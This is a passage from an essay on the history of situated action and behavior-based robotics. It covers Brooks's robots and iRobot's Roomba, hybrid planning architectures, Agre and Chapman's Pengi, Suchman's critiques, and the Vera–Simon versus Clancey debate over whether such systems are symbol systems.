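Brooks answered critics of this kind in general terms, without naming Kirsh. Nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, he wrote, and it is just as unfair to dismiss elephants because they do not play chess. He wanted to be allowed to advance in steps, as supporters of symbolic AI were. The request was reasonable, but it didn't answer Kirsh, who had given reasons to think that more steps of the same kind would not be enough. Toto's map was a partial answer, since it let the robot head for places beyond the range of its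 sensors, but Toto could not take advice about a place or compare two places.

### Hybrid robots, Cog and the Roomba

By his own standards, Brooks missed the goal he set in 1987 of insect-level intelligence within two years. Genghis was walking by 1989, but in 1991 Brooks still called the number of sensors and motors on current robots "pitiful" compared with even simple organisms such as insects. He considered a successor with 23 motors and over 150 sensors nowhere near as complex as an insect. He had also wanted robots that could survive for months without human help, but loose chips kept Herbert far from that.

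In 1990 Brooks listed four problems that his approach had to solve soon. Designers needed to make more than about a dozen behaviors cooperate, merge information from several senses where a task required it, and automate the design of both the behaviors and the connections between them. A year later he reported new methods for switching behaviors on and off. A six-legged robot had also learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, using a switch on its belly that signaled when it had fallen. However, it learned only when to use behaviors that its designers had supplied. An attempt to produce entirely new behaviors through simulated evolution failed.

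Other roboticists encountered the first problem. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whose 1991 experiments Gat quoted, found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so they could not design the layers independently. A small change at the bottom could force them to redesign the whole controller. Communicating through the world often failed too, because similar situations called for different actions depending on what the robot was doing.

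Several groups responded by restoring a planner as the top layer. Their robots had a fast layer that linked sensors to motors with almost no memory, a middle layer that used a record of past events to choose among behaviors, and a slow layer that planned ahead. Connell, Herbert's programmer, developed one of these designs. Gat's robot Alfred used another at a 1993 competition, where it was the only entrant to complete an event that involved finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. Alfred followed walls until its sequence of turns matched only one place on its map, then planned a path by simple search. It could not detect coffeepots, so people had to tell it when it was near one.

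In 1991 Brooks had dismissed such hybrids, arguing that they only postponed the limitations of the reasoning system. By 1998 Gat described the three-layer design as the de facto standard. Brooks was right that the fast layer should not wait for the planner, but the popularity of hybrids counts against his view that robots don't need a planner.

In 1993 Brooks moved on to building Cog, a humanoid upper body with cameras for eyes. He hoped that a machine with a humanlike body would develop humanlike intelligence by interacting with people. Gat knew of no published results from the project when he wrote his 1998 survey. Cog later learned to look at moving objects and reach for things it saw, but these skills did not lead to reasoning or conversation.

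The approach was more successful in a product. In 1990, Brooks, Helen Greiner and Colin Angle founded the company that became iRobot. Angle had built Genghis as a student. The company's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002, at first had no map. It spiraled outward, followed walls and turned away from furniture, using its sensors to switch between these behaviors. The design kept the central idea of behavior-based robotics, but applied it to a task where wandering is nearly good enough. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map and clean in rows. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan to hand ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer of its robots. The bankruptcy is little evidence about Brooks's original design, because iRobot had by then supplemented it with maps.

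### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that companies could not teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos of people. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which video does not record.

Some developers now build robot controllers from models that can already handle language. Google DeepMind, for example, has built robot-control models on top of Gemini, its general-purpose model.

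Such models are hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that higher intelligence has to be built up from sensing and moving. Language models learned to reason and converse largely from text, and developers connected them to robot bodies afterward. A defender of Brooks could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models inherited the results of human experience. That may be true, but a defender who argues this gives up Brooks's practical advice, because the developers did not have to build an artificial insect first.

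Brooks's belief that sensing and moving are the harder part of intelligence has held up better. Language models were writing fluent prose while robots still struggled to handle ordinary household objects. If he is right that dexterity depends on touch, training robots on more video will not be enough to teach them to handle such objects well.

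## Where Agre, Brooks and Suchman agreed and differed

Agre, Chapman, Brooks and Suchman knew one another's work at first hand. Agre and Chapman thanked Suchman for introducing them to ethnomethodology, and Brooks for commenting on drafts and for "various sorts of support." Brooks also supervised Chapman's thesis, which presented Sonja, and Chapman wrote in it that he could not have asked for a better adviser. He also thanked Connell and Horswill, who had both worked with Brooks, for reading drafts.

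In his 1991 survey, Brooks wrote that around 1984 several researchers began to worry about how an intelligent system could keep up with a changing world. By his account, Agre and Chapman observed that most of what people do all day is routine activity rather than problem solving, while Brooks himself insisted on complete robots with real sensors. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the institute where Shakey was built, showed that an observer can properly speak of a machine's beliefs and goals even if the machine manipulates no symbols while it runs.

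In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach, a state of a machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every situation in which the machine can be in that state. Suppose a wire in a robot goes high only when an obstacle is within a meter. A high wire then carries the information that an obstacle is near, although the robot stores no statement about obstacles. The designers wrote such conditions in logic and derived a circuit from them, so the symbolic reasoning took place before the robot was switched on. The guarantee that a state carries the intended information depends on the designers' assumptions about the world. If a stray reflection can also set the wire high, a high wire does not carry the information that an obstacle is near.

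### What they had in common

Suchman, Agre, Chapman and Brooks all treated routine activity as the normal case. They held that people and well-designed machines work out what to do from moment to moment, and rely on their surroundings for much of what classical AI assigned to a world model. Pengi looked at the board to find out where an ice cube would stop, and Herbert's arm started to move when its wheels stopped. Agre and Chapman reported that taking part in events, instead of trying to control them, had greatly simplified the machinery they needed.

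However, they drew different lessons for machines. Agre, Chapman and Brooks treated reliance on surroundings as a design principle. Suchman had observed this reliance in people, and her recordings showed a machine that could not do the same because it detected so little of what its users did.

Both MIT groups also believed that abstract thought grows out of concrete activity. Chapman and Agre argued for this in a 1986 paper. They pointed to child development, in which abstract reasoning appears late, whereas Brooks pointed to evolution. Neither group built a system that progressed from concrete activity to abstract thought.

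### Philosophy, biology and engineering

Agre looked for people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, and found Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They led him to Garfinkel and to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, which starts from people's practical involvement with familiar things. At first he could not understand these works because he read every sentence as the specification of a mechanism. He made progress once he read them as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like. His colleagues had the same difficulty when he tried to explain the ideas, and he later admitted that he had caused bad feeling by forcing Heidegger on them.

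In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), under the heading "It isn't German philosophy," Brooks acknowledged that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, including Agre and Chapman's, but said that he had arrived at it purely through engineering.

Outside engineering, Brooks drew on biology. His 1991 survey describes a patient, TOB, who could talk sensibly about dolphins when shown a picture of one, but who thought a dolphin was a fish or a bird when asked in words. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. Brooks took this as evidence against a central store of knowledge that every part of the mind consults. He also cited patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. When one hemisphere lacked the information to explain what they had done, they made up an explanation, apparently sincerely.

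Brooks concluded that introspection is a poor guide to how the mind works. This casts some doubt on the explanations in Agre's notebooks, but less on the events he recorded.

| | Suchman | Agre and Chapman | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | People using machines | Everyday human activity | Robots with animal-like abilities |
| Outside influences | Ethnomethodology | Ethnomethodology, Heidegger | Biology |
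| Main evidence | Video recordings | Notebooks and simulated agents | Physical robots |
| Plans | Resources for action | A form of communication | Absent from his early robots |
| Representation | Something people make and use | Deictic | Partial and tied to a task |

Brooks was closer to Agre and Chapman on representation than his slogans suggest. He credited them with formalizing his practice of having a robot consult the world instead of a model, which removed the need to identify individual objects. But they offered deictic representation as a general theory that also applied to people, whereas Brooks was mainly interested in how much a robot could do without representations.

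### Plans as communication

The one-sentence directions from Agre's flat to the subway show most clearly what Agre and Chapman took from Suchman. "The hill" was enough because the walkers could see only one hill from the corner where they had to turn. They had to realize that the parking lot before "the first right" did not count as a street. If slush or garbage blocked the way, they were expected to go around it, whatever the directions said.

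A program for a simple executive would have to spell all this out, but the directions could omit it because the walkers shared the writer's knowledge of cities and could look around. Agre and Chapman proposed that all plans work like this, including those people make for themselves. In their view, people learn to plan by talking with others during shared tasks, and using one's own plan is much like following someone else's instructions. Three walkers on one route are too little evidence for such a general theory, which also fits some cases badly, such as imagining a route without putting it into words.

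Agre and Chapman filmed pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games, much as Suchman had filmed pairs at the copier. When one player said "Turn left!", the other often did not turn at once. The player might have to reach a doorway or kill a monster first, and neither player regarded the delay as disobedience. In the game Gauntlet, one player told the other not to go below an imaginary line, because monsters would then stream around a wall. Both later crossed the line, though nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they understood that it was time to attack those monsters. Sonja reproduced a little of this flexibility, since it could put off an instruction while it dealt with a ghost, whereas Brooks's early robots could not take verbal instructions.

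Brooks's group later built robots for people to interact with, and Suchman criticized two of them, Cog and Kismet, in the 2007 edition of her book. Kismet was a robotic head with a mobile face that Cynthia Breazeal developed in the same laboratory. Suchman argued that the robots' designers treated a body, emotions and sociability as components to add to a machine, and so kept the old picture of intelligence as something contained in an individual. She also pointed out that publicity images left out the computers and people that kept the robots running. On film, Kismet responded aptly to Breazeal, but when Suchman and some colleagues visited, they could not get intelligible reactions from it. One visit is little evidence of how Kismet usually behaved with strangers. Suchman's point about the hidden work is stronger, and it follows from her copier study, in which the machine made sense only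 with the help of the people around it.

### Simulated worlds and physical robots

Brooks thought that researchers could test ideas about intelligence only with real sensors in surroundings that change. By this standard Pengi, which read its game's data directly, proved little. In his reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted that researchers should build complete agents and test them in real environments, but denied that the environments had to be physical.

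Oren Etzioni proposed "softbots", programs that work inside an operating system or a database. A Unix softbot's sensors are commands that list files, and its effectors are commands that move or compress them. It has incomplete information, and other users change things while it works, so it has to combine planning with acting. Experiments with softbots are cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers can study planning without first working for years on motors and cameras.

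Etzioni was right that a softbot, like a robot, can face a changing world that its designers did not simplify for it. An operating system is such a world, because other people built it for their own purposes. However, a command that lists files returns clean text, so the softbot does not have to interpret sonar echoes or camera images. Researchers could therefore use softbots to test Agre and Chapman's claims about plans, but not Brooks's claims about perception.

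### Were they symbol systems all along?

Herbert Simon, who had helped to formulate the physical symbol system hypothesis, and his colleague Alonso Vera wrote the sharpest reply. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots were symbol systems themselves and so did not threaten the hypothesis. Agre and Suchman had commented on drafts, and both published replies in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*.

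Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, meaning that the system can use the pattern to affect that thing or be affected by it. A symbol system stores such patterns, builds structures out of them, and links them to its senses and muscles. Symbols need not be words, and the system need not be conscious of them. A driver's eyes and brain turn a complicated image into a symbol for "the road curves left", which triggers a symbol for "turn left". Brooks's robots likewise turn sonar readings into messages and those messages into movement.

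Vera and Simon thought Pengi's the-bee-I-am-chasing could be a symbol even though it can refer to a different bee from one moment to the next. Words like "this" and "she" also change what they refer to, and ordinary language is still symbolic.

They also described a symbolic program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by acting on what it sees. In this puzzle, a player moves a pile of disks from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. A different kind of program, a planner, moves all the disks except the largest to peg B, then the largest to C, then the others on top of it. It breaks down the moves of the smaller piles in the same way, so it has to remember its unfinished goals. But it doesn't look at the pegs, so it fails if someone moves a disk.

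The second program keeps only one goal at a time. It looks for the largest disk not yet on C. If that disk cannot move, the program finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a disk that is free. With three disks, disk 3 is stuck under disk 2, which is stuck under disk 1, so disk 1 goes to C. The program then looks again and moves disk 2 to B. Disk 1 is now in the way on C, so it goes to B, and disk 3 can move to C. Three more moves finish the puzzle. If someone interferes, the program carries on from the new position.

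This shows that a program can use symbols and rules and still decide afresh at every step. "The largest disk in the way" also identifies a disk by its role, as Pengi's representations do. Vera and Simon added that beginners often use a method like this and rely more on planning as they improve. That counts against the idea that practice makes plans unnecessary, at least for a puzzle that doesn't change between moves.

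Vera and Simon were less persuasive about Suchman's example of a canoeist in rapids. She had written that the canoeist plans a course but in the end abandons it and falls back on skill. They objected that a canoeist who expected to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and that plans are usually strategies that take account of current information. But as they noted, Suchman had allowed on the same page that a plan can determine how the canoeist starts. The two sides largely agree about what happens on the river but disagree about whether to call the canoeist's skill a stored strategy. In another passage of her book that Vera and Simon quoted, Suchman called plans "an artifact of our reasoning about action" and denied that they are the mechanism that generates action.

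Agre (1993) gave his own reply to Vera and Simon in *The Symbolic Worldview*, and he later described the exchange as frustrating. In a message to a mailing list, he called Simon brilliant and did not doubt his good faith. But he complained that Vera and Simon had read every departure from their theory of mind as behaviorism, the older school that explained action by stimulus and response, and every departure from their idea of objectivity as relativism. Their article supports the first complaint, since it says that situated action strikingly resembles classical behaviorism, but support for the second is harder to find there.

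William Clancey, who had built expert systems before he joined the critics, made the most useful objection in *Situated Action* (1993), his reply to Vera and Simon's paper of the same main title. He accused them of confusing the symbols that people read, write and interpret, such as words and diagrams, with structures inside an organism that a scientist describes as a code. Biologists describe DNA as a code, but the organism does not interpret its DNA as meaning anything. Clancey also complained that Vera and Simon's definition put vending machines, cats and people in one category, which gave engineers no help in designing robots. He did not deny that people plan or form mental images. He proposed that the brain forms new structures during each activity instead of retrieving stored ones. This proposal relied on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory and was more speculative than his criticism.

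Vera and Simon stretched the word "symbol" too far. Their definition requires a system that stores symbols and builds structures from them, but they classified Brooks's robots as "orthodox symbol systems" merely because the robots converted sensor readings into messages and then into movements. In a footnote they also said they believed a neural network for steering a vehicle was symbolic, but declined to discuss why. If a symbol is any internal pattern that stands for something and guides behavior, the hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols is hardly surprising and no longer conflicts with anything Brooks built.

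They were right, however, that Pengi has representations. Agre and Chapman had never denied this and had proposed a theory of those representations. Settling the definition of "symbol" still leaves open Kirsh's more specific question of whether some tasks require concepts that a system can recombine freely.

### Agre on why reform was difficult

In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre gave four reasons why it is hard to build an alternative to the standard methods of AI. Researchers are unaware of many of the assumptions behind their practice. Even when they have a different intuition, they may not be able to turn it into a new kind of program. If they succeed, colleagues can describe the program in the old vocabulary and conclude that it contains nothing new. One new method is never enough for a realistic task, so its inventors fill the gaps with standard methods, which make the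 whole design more conventional.

Vera and Simon's article illustrates the third obstacle. Agre observed that "planning" refers to specific algorithms when AI researchers describe programs, but to almost any orderly behavior when they describe people. Anyone who rejects the algorithms then seems to be denying that people act in an orderly way. But this explanation can also protect an idea that really is old, because its author can always blame the critics' vocabulary. Agre partly avoided this problem by conceding that his programs were technically only incremental advances. He and Winograd had each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded, and Agre thought they were both right.

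Agre proposed what he called a critical technical practice, whose practitioners would keep building systems but also use history, philosophy and social science to examine the assumptions behind them. When a program ran into trouble, they should ask whether the trouble was superficial or a symptom of a deeper confusion, revise their ideas, build again, and expect to get stuck on a more instructive problem. Agre advised them to judge a colleague's project by how rigorously the colleague grappled with its difficulties, even if they thought the view of human nature behind it was wrong. He had once hoped to replace the foundations of AI altogether, but he now considered a clean break impossible.

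The proposal describes well how Agre learned from RA and Pengi. It is less convincing as a program for others, because he gave no example of a group of researchers using it to build a better system. He added that he was probably no longer following this path himself.

Agre also doubted that Pengi was popular only because of its ideas. The paper on Pengi appeared as the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military research program, was turning toward autonomous battlefield robots. Planning researchers began to write about uncertain and changing environments, and funders and researchers soon agreed on the need for "autonomous agents". Agre and Chapman had little to do with this. Agre could not tell whether military thinking had influenced their work without their noticing, or had made their laboratory more tolerant of it.

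Agre and Chapman's essay on plans grew out of papers for a 1987 workshop held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which also supported the MIT laboratory. But DARPA funded Vera and Simon's rebuttal too, so military interest does not explain why Agre and Chapman rejected planning, though it may explain why so many people cited Pengi.

By 1997 some AI researchers regarded the critics as a new establishment. Agre denied that they had ever tried to form a school or movement, and described Clancey, Dreyfus, Suchman, Winograd and others as a thoroughly mixed group. The record supports him, because although these people read one another's drafts and supervised one another's students, they had no common program, and Brooks publicly disowned the philosophy that Agre considered essential. Agre nonetheless reported that research on agents interacting with their surroundings had become a reasonably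 well established approach within AI.
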